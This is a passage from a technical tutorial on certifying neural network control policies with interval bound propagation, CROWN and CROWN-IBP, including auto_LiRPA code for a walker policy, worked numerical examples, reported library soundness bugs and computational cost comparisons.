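In pseudocode, the whole method for the upper limits is:

```
Input: weights W[1..L], biases b[1..L],
       observation s, perturbation radius ε

# Forward pass
Use IBP to compute the range of every neuron in z[1], ..., z[L−1]
For every hidden neuron, choose from its range
    a lower line  aLow·z + cLow
    an upper line aUp·z  + cUp

# Backward pass
A ← identity matrix
d ← 0
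for k = L down to 1:
    d ← d + A·b[k]
    A ← A·W[k]
    if k > 1:
        P ← A with negative entries set to 0
        N ← A with positive entries set to 0
        d ← d + P·cUp[k−1] + N·cLow[k−1]
        A ← P·diag(aUp[k−1]) + N·diag(aLow[k−1])

# Concretisation
upper ← A·s + d + ε·(sum of |A| along each row)
```

The backward pass for the lower limits is the same, except that it swaps the upper and lower lines and subtracts the last term instead of adding it.

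The pass visits the layers in the same order as gradient backpropagation, but it propagates bounds instead of derivatives. Li and colleagues also note this similarity. The two coincide when every ReLU is stable, because the policy is then linear over the whole input box. In that case, the final A is the gradient of the action with respect to the observation, and the bounds are exact.

### Concretisation: from a linear bound to a number

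At the end of the backward pass, each torque has an upper bound of the form a·ŝ + d, where a is a row of 17 coefficients for the walker. Concretisation turns this into a number by finding its largest value over the allowed observations. Each reading can move by at most ε, so the worst case raises every reading with a positive coefficient by ε and lowers every reading with a negative one by ε. The result is

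a·s + d + ε‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The lower limit is the lower linear bound's value at s minus ε times the same kind of sum.

The ℓ1 norm appears because it is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm that defines the input box. The dual norm of a is the largest value that a·δ can take when δ has norm at most 1. If the perturbation is limited by its Euclidean length instead, the dual is the Euclidean norm. If it is limited by the sum of its absolute changes, the dual is the largest absolute coefficient. Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove the formula for all these cases. When the sensors have different error limits εᵢ, ε‖a‖₁ becomes the sum of εᵢ|aᵢ|.

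The coefficients also help test how loose the limit is. Their signs identify a corner of the input box where the linear bound is largest. Running the policy once on that corner gives an action it can output, so the true maximum lies between this action and the computed limit.

### Why the limits are sound

At every point in the backward pass, and for every allowed observation, the torque is at most the current coefficients times the current layer's values, plus the constant.

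The upper bound on the torque starts as an equality. An affine layer only rewrites the right-hand side, so the bound still holds. At an activation function, the pass replaces each term with something at least as large, using the upper line for a positive coefficient and the lower line for a negative one. When the pass reaches the observation, concretisation takes the maximum over all allowed observations, so no allowed perturbation can push the torque above the result. Xu and colleagues prove the same result for general computational graphs, in which layers may branch and rejoin.

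The lines are valid only within the ranges used to draw them, so the proof needs sound ranges, which IBP guarantees. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, deliberately give up this guarantee. They run the network on random perturbed inputs and use the smallest and largest value seen at each neuron as its range. For a single neuron, about 4,600 samples give 99% confidence that the range covers at least 99.9% of the allowed inputs. On image classifiers, their method certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods, which suggests how much looseness the hidden ranges can cause. But the resulting limits are not sound in the sense used here, because they hold only with high probability and an adversary looks for the rare inputs that random sampling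 tends to miss.

### The example network

The example policy from the previous section has g₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and action g₁ + ½g₂. The clean observation is (1, 0) and ε is 0.1. IBP gives h₁ − h₂ the range [−0.4, 0.4], so g₁ is unstable. The other three ReLUs are stable and output their inputs unchanged.

For the upper limit, g₁ has a positive coefficient, so its upper line 0.5(h₁ − h₂) + 0.2 replaces it:

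action ≤ 0.5(h₁ − h₂) + 0.2 + 0.5(h₁ + h₂) = h₁ + 0.2.

The terms in h₂ have cancelled. Substituting h₁ = x₁ + x₂ gives

action ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 0.2.

At (1, 0) the right-hand side is 1.2, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 2. The upper limit is therefore 1.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.4, compared with 1.6 for IBP and a true maximum of 1.3. The linear bound is largest at (1.1, 0.1), where the policy outputs 1.3, so this one evaluation is enough to show that the limit is at most 0.1 too high.

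For the lower limit, the line α(h₁ − h₂) replaces g₁:

action ≥ α(h₁ − h₂) + ½(h₁ + h₂) = x₁ + 2αx₂.

The smallest value of this expression over the input box is 0.9 − 0.2α. A slope of α = 0 gives 0.9, the true minimum, and IBP+backward then bounds the action by [0.9, 1.4].

Full CROWN first runs a backward pass on the second layer's pre-activation values. For h₁ − h₂ this gives (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so the range is [−0.2, 0.2]. This lowers the upper line for g₁ to 0.5(h₁ − h₂) + 0.1 and the upper limit on the action to 1.3. The lower limit does not change, because the lower line αz does not depend on the range once α is fixed.

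| Method | With lower slope 0 | With lower slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0.8, 1.6] | [0.8, 1.6] |
| IBP+backward | [0.9, 1.4] | [0.7, 1.4] |
| Full CROWN | [0.9, 1.3] | [0.7, 1.3] |
| True range | [0.9, 1.3] | [0.9, 1.3] |

IBP has the same range in both columns because it does not use the slope.

### When the backward bound is looser than IBP

With slope 1, the backward pass gives a lower limit of 0.7, which is worse than IBP's 0.8. Full CROWN's better ranges do not help. This can happen because IBP is the special case of CROWN with horizontal lines. For every neuron, stable or not, IBP's lower line is the activation function's value at l and its upper line is the value at u. All the slopes are zero, so the coefficients become zero at the last hidden layer, and the pass stops there with IBP's limits.

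IBP bounds an unstable ReLU with horizontal lines at 0 and u. For g₁ in the example, whose input range is symmetric about zero, the chord and the lower line enclose half the area between IBP's lines, whether the lower slope is 0 or 1. But with slope 1, the lower line falls to l at the left end of the range, so the relaxation allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces and IBP rules out. At x₂ = −0.1, it allows g₁ to be as low as −0.2.

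Marzari and colleagues work through an example where the same problem is worse, using a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and ε = 2. The exact output range is [−33, 18.89]. IBP gives [−56, 32], and a backward pass with IBP's ranges and slope 0 everywhere gives [−42, 24.3], which removes about 60% of IBP's excess width. One first-layer neuron has the range [−10, 18], so the area rule would set its slope to 1. Repeating the calculation with that slope gives a lower limit of −66, which is looser than IBP's −56.

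Zhang and colleagues (2019) found the same effect in image classifiers trained with IBP. They computed the verified error in three ways. In the table, "parallel lines" refers to the convex adversarial polytope, a method equivalent to Fast-Lin.

| Images | ε | IBP | Full CROWN | Parallel lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
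| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| Colour photographs | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| Colour photographs | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

At ε = 0.3, IBP could guarantee the label for about 89% of the digits and full CROWN for only about 35%. These networks had learned weights that suit IBP, so IBP's intervals were already fairly tight and sloped lines could improve them little. CROWN's lower lines probably account for much of the gap. Parallel lines, which allow negative outputs at every unstable ReLU, did worst in every row. The area rule avoids negative outputs at some neurons by choosing slope 0 for the lower line.

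For ReLU policies, slope 0 removes the problem. Xu and colleagues note that it makes the relaxation provably tighter than IBP. To see why, suppose the backward pass stops at some hidden layer and uses IBP's intervals for that layer. Stopping at the last hidden layer gives IBP's own output bounds. Going back through an affine layer can tighten these bounds but not loosen them, because coefficients combine before their absolute values are taken. Going back through a ReLU does not loosen them either, because over the range [l, u] the lower line never falls below IBP's lower limit and the upper line never rises above IBP's upper limit. The final bounds are therefore at least as tight as IBP's on both sides.

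Slope 1 is sometimes a better choice than slope 0. If the example instead uses g₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 0.3), IBP gives the ReLU's input the range [−0.1, 0.7], and the lower limit on the action becomes 0.9 + 0.1α. Slope 1 gives the true minimum, 1.0, whereas slope 0 gives 0.9. The area rule also picks slope 1 here, since 0.7 is larger than 0.1. Always using slope 0 protects against bounds looser than IBP's but loses some tightness at neurons that are mostly active.

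The guarantee does not extend to tanh policies, because a tangent can go outside IBP's interval. Consider a policy that outputs tanh(x) for a single reading x between −1 and 1. IBP gives the exact range, about [−0.76, 0.76]. The upper line, a tangent that passes through the curve's left end, has a slope of 0.82 and reaches 0.87 at x = 1, so the backward pass gives [−0.87, 0.87]. The same can happen when a policy uses a final tanh to keep its torques between −1 and 1. Bounding the value before this tanh and then applying tanh to both limits is better, and doing so doesn't loosen the bounds because tanh is increasing.

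For any activation function, one can compute limits with both IBP and the backward pass, then keep the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. Both methods are sound, so the true range lies inside the intersection of their intervals. With slope 1, the example's intersection is [0.8, 1.4]. The intersection is never looser than the IBP interval and takes little extra computation, since the forward pass has already done everything except IBP's last layer. The CROWN-IBP paper's loss function instead uses a weighted average of the two lower limits, which is also sound but never better than the higher of the two.

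### How the hybrid differs from full CROWN

IBP+backward and full CROWN run the same backward pass on the action. They can differ only in the pre-activation ranges they use to construct the linear relaxations.

With one hidden layer, IBP and full CROWN compute the same pre-activation ranges. Both are exact for the first layer, and CROWN's backward pass from that layer reaches the observation after one multiplication by W[1], without passing through an activation function. If IBP with a backward pass and full CROWN also choose their slopes in the same way, they produce the same relaxation lines and the same bounds on the action.

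With two hidden layers, as in the walker policy, the ranges from IBP and full CROWN can differ only in the second layer. Full CROWN bounds each second-layer neuron by linear functions of the observation, so paths that cancel do not widen the neuron's range as they do in IBP. The differences can build up in a deeper policy because IBP computes each layer's ranges from those of the layer before.

Full CROWN's extra work does not always tighten the final limits. In the network of Marzari and colleagues, only one neuron in the second hidden layer is unstable. With slope 0, full CROWN gives it the range [−36, 28], the same as IBP, and the final limits do not change. Under the area rule, narrower ranges can even loosen a limit. They always lower the chord of an unstable ReLU, but they can also make u larger than |l|, which switches the lower slope from 0 to 1.

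Some methods fall between the two. Xu and colleagues describe one that carries linear bounds forward through the network to obtain the hidden-layer ranges, then runs a single backward pass for the output. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) instead shortens the backward passes. Each pass stops at an intermediate layer and inserts linear bounds already computed for that layer, rather than continuing to the input. Both methods keep some of the dependence between neurons that IBP discards.

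## How auto_LiRPA computes the bounds

The pseudocode for the backward pass is written for networks in which each layer feeds only the next one. In many policies, a layer feeds more than one other layer. For example, a skip connection may add an early layer's output to a later one, or an actor and a critic may share their first layers. auto_LiRPA treats any such network as a graph of small operations, so it needs only a local rule for each operation and an order in which to apply the rules.

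### From PyTorch code to a graph

The library runs the PyTorch policy once on a dummy input and records each operation as a node, with arrows to the nodes that use its output. The observation, weights and biases are nodes with no incoming arrows. Usually only the observation has a perturbation, but Xu and colleagues also perturb the weights to bound how much this can change a network's loss.

Tracing records only the operations run on the dummy input. If the policy's Python code has an `if` statement that uses different weights when the torso is low, the graph contains only the branch the dummy input took. The bounds may then be wrong for observations that take the other branch.

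Each type of operation has its own class, whose main methods are listed in auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*. `forward` computes the ordinary value, and `interval_propagate` computes an interval for the output from intervals for the inputs. `bound_backward` takes the backward pass's current coefficients on the operation's output and returns coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant. For a ReLU, `bound_backward` uses the sign of each coefficient to choose the upper or lower line.

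### The order of the backward pass

When several later nodes use the same output, the order of the backward pass affects the result. Suppose a ReLU's output r feeds two nodes that compute 3r and 2r, and the action is their difference, which is just r. If the ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, its upper line is 0.5z + 0.5, and its lower line with slope 0 is zero. Replacing r separately on each path gives the upper bound

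3(0.5z + 0.5) − 2 · 0 = 1.5z + 1.5,

which reaches 3 at z = 1. Adding the coefficients first gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the bound 0.5z + 0.5 reaches only 1, the true maximum. Both limits are sound, but adding first keeps the cancellation. It also means that the pass handles each node once, however many paths run through it.

The algorithm of Xu and colleagues therefore waits until a node has received coefficients from all its relevant successors:

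1. Follow the arrows backwards from the action and count, for each node, the successors that the action depends on.
2. Give the action node an identity matrix as its coefficients and every other node zeros. Put the action node in a queue.
3. Take a node from the queue and apply its backward rule. Add the resulting coefficients to those of its inputs, and the constant to a running total.
4. Lower the count of each of those inputs by one. If a count reaches zero and the node is an operation, put it in the queue.
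5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty, then concretise the linear bound that remains.

Step 1 ignores successors that do not affect the action. Without this rule, the backward pass would get stuck when an actor shares layers with a critic, because the critic's nodes never enter the queue and the last shared layer's count would never reach zero.

### Asking for the bounds of a policy

auto_LiRPA's *Installation* page requires Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later, and installs the library from its GitHub repository. PyPI (2022), the public index from which Python's installer normally downloads packages, has only a release from September 2022. The repository is more active. Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA*, a catalogue page that reproduces the project's README, has a December 2025 entry about bounding the derivatives of networks with tanh and sigmoid units. The same README lists a team led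 from the University of Illinois and an open-source BSD licence. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which uses auto_LiRPA as its core, won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025.

The following code bounds the six torques of a walker policy. The variable `obs` holds one normalised observation as a 1-by-17 tensor.

```python
import torch
from auto_LiRPA import (BoundedModule, BoundedTensor,
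                        PerturbationLpNorm)

policy = torch.nn.Sequential(
    torch.nn.Linear(17, 64), torch.nn.ReLU(),
    torch.nn.Linear(64, 64), torch.nn.ReLU(),
    torch.nn.Linear(64, 6))
# Load the trained weights here.

net = BoundedModule(policy, torch.zeros(1, 17))
box = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=float("inf"), eps=0.05)
x = BoundedTensor(obs, box)
lower, upper = net.compute_bounds(x=(x,), method="CROWN-IBP")
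```

`BoundedModule` builds the graph, `PerturbationLpNorm` describes the allowed error, and `BoundedTensor` attaches that error to the observation. `lower` and `upper` each have one row per observation and one column per torque, so the same call returns 256 rows for a batch of 256 observations in `obs`.

### Which method to name

The `method` argument determines where the pre-activation bounds come from. The library calls them intermediate bounds, because it may need ranges for operations other than activation functions. auto_LiRPA documents these main choices:

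| `method` | Intermediate bounds | Bounds on the action |
|---|---|---|
| `IBP` | IBP | IBP |
| `CROWN-IBP` | IBP | One backward pass |
| `CROWN`, or the default `backward` | Backward passes | One backward pass |
| `CROWN-Optimized` or `alpha-CROWN` | CROWN, normally held fixed | Backward passes with optimised slopes |
| `Forward` | Linear bounds carried forward | Linear bounds carried forward |
| `Forward+Backward` | Linear bounds carried forward | One backward pass |

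The sample code in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* uses `method="backward"`, which runs full CROWN. The hybrid, which uses interval propagation for the intermediate bounds, requires selecting `CROWN-IBP` or setting the separate flag `IBP=True`.

With `alpha-CROWN`, the library first runs CROWN and then uses gradient steps to improve the slopes of the ReLUs' lower bounds. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library optimises only the last layer's bounds unless the user sets `fix_intermediate_layer_bounds` to false. If the search stops early, the bounds are looser but still sound.

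For the other methods, the `relu` option sets the lower slope. Setting it to `zero-lb` makes the slope always 0, which guarantees that a ReLU policy's bounds are no looser than IBP's. The default, `adaptive`, is the area rule, but auto_LiRPA's description of it contains an error. According to the description, the lower line has slope 1 when the upper line's slope is greater than one, which never happens at an unstable neuron, since u/(u − l) is less than 1 whenever l is negative. The threshold should be one half, which matches the condition u > |l| in the paper by Xu and colleagues. Under that condition the slope is 0 when u = |l|, so the example policy's limits are [0.9, 1.4].

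Users can also supply their own intermediate bounds. The library uses bounds passed as `interm_bounds` without recomputing them, so the final bounds are sound only if the supplied ones are. For bounds passed as `reference_bounds`, the library still computes its own and keeps the tighter of the two.

### Sensors with different errors

The single number `eps` gives every coordinate the same radius. To give each sensor its own, one passes the lower and upper ends of the box instead:

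```python
radius = sensor_error / obs_std
box = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=float("inf"),
                         x_L=obs - radius, x_U=obs + radius)
```

Here `sensor_error` is in physical units and `obs_std` holds the standard deviations that normalise the observation. If a knee sensor is accurate to 0.01 radians and its readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, its normalised radius is 0.02. The box can also be asymmetric, for example to exclude impossible readings beyond a joint's mechanical stop when the joint is close to it.

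### Bounding a combination of torques

Sometimes the quantity to bound is a combination of actions, such as the difference between the two hip torques. If both torques are always equal and range from 0.1 to 0.3, their difference is always zero, but subtracting their separate bounds gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

The argument `C` adds a linear layer after the action, and the backward pass starts from that layer:

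```python
C = torch.zeros(1, 1, 6)
C[0, 0, 0] = 1     # one hip
C[0, 0, 3] = -1    # the other hip
lower, upper = net.compute_bounds(x=(x,), C=C, method="CROWN-IBP")
```

If the network's last layer has the same weights for both hips, the coefficients cancel in the first step and both limits are exactly zero. Each row of `C` defines one combination, so adding a few rows can cut unreachable corners off the box around the reachable action set.

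With `return_A=True` and a list of the nodes of interest, auto_LiRPA returns the coefficients of the linear bounds along with the limits. Multiplying the absolute value of each reading's coefficient by the reading's radius shows how much that sensor adds to the limit on a torque, which may help in deciding which sensor to improve.

### Gradients of the bounds

The limits come from ordinary PyTorch operations on the weights, such as multiplication, addition and picking out positive entries. PyTorch can therefore differentiate them like any other output:

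```python
width = (upper - lower).sum()
width.backward()
```

After these two lines, every weight has a gradient that measures how a small change in it would change the total width of the bounds. A training loop can use this gradient to narrow the bounds. Without differentiable bounds, one could measure a policy's guaranteed range after training but would have no efficient way to reduce it. Li and colleagues also use differentiable bounds to train controllers together with functions that certify their stability. The slope search in `alpha-CROWN` relies on them too, but it holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the slopes.

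The bounds can jump where `adaptive` switches slopes. One neuron in the example policy is exactly at this switching point, so an arbitrarily small increase in its bias drops the lower limit on the action from 0.9 to about 0.7. The gradient does not indicate that such a jump is near. With `zero-lb` the slope never switches, which is a reason to prefer it in training.

### Loss fusion

For a classifier with 200 labels, the backward pass carries about 200 rows of coefficients, so training takes a great deal of computation. Xu and colleagues avoid this with loss fusion, which adds the loss function to the graph and bounds its single output directly, so the backward pass carries one row. On a 200-label image dataset, this made training about 50 times faster, according to auto_LiRPA's *Examples*.

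For a classifier, the loss is the logarithm of

S = Σ exp(−mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds that of label i, and the sum includes the correct label itself, with margin zero. The older approach computes a lower limit for each margin separately and inserts all of them into this formula, as though one perturbation could make every margin as small as possible at once. Loss fusion encloses each exponential between lines and bounds the whole sum. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is at least as tight, provided that both approaches use the same ranges for the margins.

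A policy has no labels, but one can fuse the squared change in its action,

D(ŝ) = Σᵢ (πᵢ(ŝ) − πᵢ(s))².

A small wrapper makes D the output node:

```python
class ActionChange(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, policy):
        super().__init__()
        self.policy = policy

    def forward(self, obs, clean_action):
        d = self.policy(obs) - clean_action
        return (d * d).sum(dim=1, keepdim=True)

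fused = BoundedModule(ActionChange(policy),
                      (torch.zeros(1, 17), torch.zeros(1, 6)))
_, worst = fused.compute_bounds(x=(x, policy(obs)),
                                method="CROWN-IBP",
                                bound_lower=False)
```

The clean action is a second input without a perturbation, so the library treats it as a constant. Setting `bound_lower=False` skips the lower bound, which isn't needed because the smallest possible change is always zero.

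Fusing D has a drawback that the theorem's condition hides. The action is now an intermediate node, so under `CROWN-IBP` its range comes from IBP and is looser than the range from a backward pass. In the example policy, the clean action is 1 and IBP bounds the action by [0.8, 1.6]. The change d therefore lies in [−0.2, 0.6], and the chord above d² on this interval is 0.4d + 0.12. The backward pass shows that d is at most 0.4, which gives

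d² ≤ 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.28.

Bounding the action first gives [0.9, 1.4], so d lies in [−0.1, 0.4] and d² is at most 0.16.

| Way of bounding d² | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| IBP throughout | 0.36 |
| Fused, `CROWN-IBP` | 0.28 |
| `CROWN-IBP` on the action, then squaring | 0.16 |
| Fused, `CROWN` | 0.09 |
| True maximum | 0.09 |

Passing the range [−0.1, 0.4] to the fused graph as an intermediate bound also lowers its upper limit to 0.16. With several torques and equally good ranges, the fused bound can be tighter than the sum of the squared limits, because the torques may not all reach their extremes at the same observation. But obtaining those ranges requires computing one row per torque, which fusion was meant to avoid. Avoiding those rows is worth some looseness for a classifier with hundreds of labels, but is less compelling for a walker with six torques.

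### Policies that need extra care

Many policies end in a tanh or clip their torques to [−1, 1]. Li and colleagues list tanh, minimum, maximum and hardtanh (PyTorch's name for clipping) among the operations the library supports. It is still better to compute the bounds without this last step and then apply the step to them. The user can either leave the step out of the wrapped model or pass the name of the preceding node to `compute_bounds` as `final_node_name`. If the bounds before clipping are 0.8 and 1.4, clipping changes them to 0.8 and 1.

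Normalisation layers differ in how much they loosen the bounds. Dividing the observation by fixed standard deviations is an affine operation, so it adds no slack. Neither does batch normalisation after training, when its averages are fixed. During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and spread of the current batch, so the action for one observation depends on the others in the batch. Layer normalisation always divides by the spread of the current values, which the perturbation also changes, so the library must relax a square, a square root and a division, each of which can add slack.

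Policies with memory are harder to bound because auto_LiRPA works on a fixed graph. The user has to unroll the policy over every time step, with a separate perturbed observation for each. For a walker with 17 observation values, ten steps give 170 uncertain inputs. The user can instead bound a single step and treat the memory as another input with its own interval bounds, but this discards any dependence between the memory and the current observation.

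Xie and Alanwar had to rewrite all their recurrent networks in operations that auto_LiRPA supports before it could trace them. They checked that each rewritten network gave the same output to about 13 decimal places. This check is necessary, but it doesn't measure how tight the bounds are, since equivalent formulas can have different bounds. For example, a gated recurrent unit mixes an old value h with a new value n using a gate z. If all three lie between 0 and 1, IBP bounds (1 − z)n + zh by [0, 2] and the equivalent n + z(h − n) by [−1, 2], while the true range is [0, 1].

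If an operation is missing, the user can build it from supported ones or write a new class and register it through the `custom_ops` argument. A custom class takes more work but can give tighter bounds. For example, if softsign, x/(1 + |x|), is built from supported operations, its IBP range for x between −1 and 1 is [−1, 1], because IBP treats the numerator and denominator as independent. A custom class can use the library's default interval rule for increasing functions, which evaluates softsign at both ends of the input interval and gives the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5]. For the backward pass, the user must also derive lines that bound softsign from above and below.

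### Where the software departs from the proof

The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic and correct rules for every operation. auto_LiRPA rounds to the nearest floating-point number rather than outwards, so its bounds can be slightly too tight. This error is far smaller in 64-bit precision than in 32-bit. *No Soundness in the Real World* notes that the verifier built on beta-CROWN supports both precisions.

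Errors in the rules can be much larger. In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar reported two of these errors in version 0.7.0 of the library. When they compared CROWN's limits with the network's output at sampled inputs, one output fell below a supposedly guaranteed lower limit. They then traced the cause in the source code.

The larger error occurs when a square is written as `torch.pow(x, 2)`. The library first draws the correct upper line, the chord. If the input range does not contain zero, a default setting meant to make the bounds smoother then replaces the chord with the tangent at the midpoint, which lies below the curve. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the tangent gives an upper bound of 2, but x² reaches 2.25. In a test, the upper bound was wrong for 36 of 60 random ranges. Writing the square as `x * x` avoids the problem because the library then uses a different rule that keeps the chord.

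This error does not affect the squared action change D, even with `torch.pow`, because the unperturbed observation is always allowed and the range of each change therefore contains zero. It can affect a bound on the walker's penalty for large torques, because that penalty squares the torques themselves, and a torque's range may well lie entirely above zero. It can also affect a bound on the squared distance from some other reference action.

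The other error affects chords over very narrow ranges. To avoid dividing by a number near zero, the library divides the rise of the function by u − l or by 10⁻⁸, whichever is larger. If the range is narrower than 10⁻⁸, the line is too flat. For the exponential function on [0, 10⁻⁹], the upper line has slope 0.1 when it should be about 1, so it ends below the curve. The upper lines of tanh and sigmoid have the same error for negative inputs, where those functions curve upwards.

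Xie and Alanwar's chord correction widens any such range to 10⁻⁸ before the library draws the lines. It extends a negative range to the left and any other range to the right, so the library still treats the function as curving the same way. The lines remain valid because the wider range contains the original one, and the range is just wide enough for the division to be correct. On the network where Xie and Alanwar had found the violation, the corrected bounds passed every sampled check for ε between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, while the uncorrected library still failed. They applied the correction to all their CROWN-type bounds, including CROWN-IBP.

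Their networks were unusually prone to this error because the perturbation changed one word in a long text, and its effect had almost faded by the time it reached most of the later neurons. In the network where the violation occurred, about 83% of the exponentials had input ranges narrower than 10⁻⁸ when ε was 10⁻⁸. A walker policy with ε = 0.05 should have few ranges that narrow. Even where one occurs, the upper line for tanh is at most 10⁻⁸ too low, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. The correction matters more for policies with long memories and for proofs with almost no margin.

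Forward mode had a separate numerical problem on some of the recurrent networks. With ε = 0, every method should return the network's ordinary output. IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN returned it almost exactly, but 23 of the lower bounds from the two forward-mode methods were above the true output, three of them by about 2.9 or more. Xie and Alanwar suspect the cause is rounding errors that grow from step to step.

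Two checks are easy to run on a policy. With ε = 0, the two limits on each torque should equal the ordinary action up to rounding. With the real ε, the actions at random points and corners of the input box should lie within the limits. The corner given by the signs of the linear bound's coefficients is especially worth testing, since an upper limit that is too low is most likely to fail there. A single failure shows that a limit is unsound, though passing both checks does not prove that the bounding rules are correct.

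## What the backward pass costs and how much it tightens

We can measure the compute a bound needs in forward passes, each of which is one ordinary evaluation of the policy. IBP takes about two, because it computes two numbers for every neuron instead of one. The backward pass adds compute proportional to the number of outputs, since it carries one row of coefficients for each. Full CROWN also runs a backward pass for the hidden neurons, so its compute grows with their number too. Xu and colleagues give the time complexity as O(r) for IBP, O(Dr) with the backward pass added, and O(Nr) for full CROWN, where r is the time for a forward pass, D is the number of outputs and N is the number of neurons and outputs that need bounds.

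### Counting the multiplications

A walker policy with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 6 torques has 1,088 + 4,096 + 384 = 5,568 weights. A forward pass uses each weight once, so it takes 5,568 multiplications. The counts below exclude the much smaller work of handling biases, applying slopes and concretising.

| Multiplications for | IBP | IBP+backward | Full CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
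| Ranges in the first hidden layer | 2,176 | 2,176 | 2,176 |
| Ranges in the second hidden layer | 8,192 | 8,192 | 139,264 |
| Limits on the six torques | 768 | 62,208 | 62,208 |
| Total | 11,136 | 72,576 | 203,648 |
| Total in forward passes | 2 | 13 | 37 |

The backward pass from the torques starts with an identity matrix, so its first product copies the last layer's weights. It then multiplies six rows by the other two weight matrices, which takes 6 × (4,096 + 1,088) = 31,104 multiplications for the upper limits and the same number for the lower limits. In full CROWN, the 64 neurons of the second hidden layer need 64 rows, and multiplying these by the first weight matrix takes 64 × 1,088 = 69,632 multiplications for each set of limits.

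An upper bound on a single number needs only one row and one direction. For a combination of torques, this adds 5,568 multiplications to the 10,368 needed for the hidden ranges, and the total is equivalent to about three forward passes. Bounding the fused squared change in the action takes about as many multiplications.

Full CROWN can also skip every neuron that IBP already shows to be stable, because a stable ReLU is linear whatever its exact input range. If IBP shows that half of the second layer's neurons are stable, full CROWN needs the compute of about 26 forward passes instead of 37.

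Depth raises full CROWN's cost much more than width does:

| Hidden layers | One forward pass | IBP+backward | Full CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 64 | 5,568 multiplications | 13 passes | 37 passes |
| 2 × 256 | 71,424 | 14 | 43 |
| 3 × 64 | 9,664 | 13 | 95 |
| 3 × 256 | 136,960 | 14 | 289 |

With two hidden layers, the backward pass multiplies the second layer's rows directly by the narrow 17-column matrix to reach the observation. With a third, it must first multiply that layer's rows by a full hidden-layer matrix. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) gives the complexity of full CROWN as O(n³κ²) for κ layers of at most n neurons, compared with O(n²κ) for a forward pass.

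The hidden ranges can also come from carrying linear bounds forward, which takes computation proportional to the number of inputs. With two hidden layers, this gives the same ranges as full CROWN for the same number of multiplications. With three hidden layers of 64 units, forward linear ranges followed by one backward pass take about as much computation as 41 forward passes, compared with 95 for full CROWN, but the ranges can be looser. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), which bounds neural controllers, explains that a forward method relaxes each layer without regard to how later layers use it. The paper describes CROWN's bounds as often significantly tighter for a moderate amount of extra computation.

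### Why measured times differ from the counts

A processor finishes 5,568 multiplications in around a microsecond. In a policy this small, PyTorch can easily spend longer starting each operation than doing the arithmetic. The running time then depends mostly on how many operations PyTorch runs, and a bound for one observation may take far more than 13 times as long as a forward pass. Batching reduces this overhead because each call processes 256 observations. The six rows of coefficients also go through each layer in one matrix product, so bounding six torques need not take six times as long as bounding one.

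Xie and Alanwar timed both effects on recurrent text classifiers, bounding a single margin. For one lower limit on one number, the count above gives three forward passes for the hybrid and two for IBP, a ratio of 1.5. On their longest inputs, auto_LiRPA's CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as its IBP. But their own IBP code on one processor thread was 10 to 25 times faster than the library's IBP on four, so the choice of software affected running time more than the choice between IBP and the hybrid.

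Building the library's graph took between 45 seconds and almost seven minutes, while computing one CROWN-IBP bound took about 2 to 10 seconds. The graphs were huge because the library had to unroll the network over more than a thousand words. A walker policy has only a handful of operations, and the same graph works for every observation, so one only needs to build it once, outside the training loop.

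### Time and memory during training

Xu and colleagues measured the cost of training image classifiers in 2020, on four Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. The absolute times are history, but the ratios are still informative. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels, one pass through the training data cost:

| Training | Time | Relative to ordinary | GPU memory | Relative to ordinary |
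|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.89 s | 1 | 4.42 GB | 1 |
| IBP | 22.23 s | 1.87 | 7.06 GB | 1.60 |
| IBP+backward | 56.05 s | 4.71 | 20.52 GB | 4.64 |
| IBP+backward with loss fusion | 33.40 s | 2.81 | 10.34 GB | 2.34 |

The figures for IBP and loss fusion are close to the predicted two and three forward passes. Without fusion, ten rows in one direction should take about 12 forward passes, but the measured ratio is 4.71. This is probably partly because a graphics card processes the rows together, and because some of the time in ordinary training, such as loading images, does not grow with the number of rows.

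Memory was the harder limit, because PyTorch has to keep the coefficients at every layer, for every image and every label, to compute gradients. On a larger network, ResNeXt, the hybrid without fusion used 43.68 of the 44 GB available and took 8.98 times as long as ordinary training. Two other networks did not fit in memory. The largest batch that fit for the seven-layer network was 3,000 images with IBP, 1,700 with the fused hybrid and 600 with the unfused one. When each method used its largest batch, the fused hybrid's training time rose to 3.71 times that of ordinary training, and the unfused hybrid's rose to 6.13 times.

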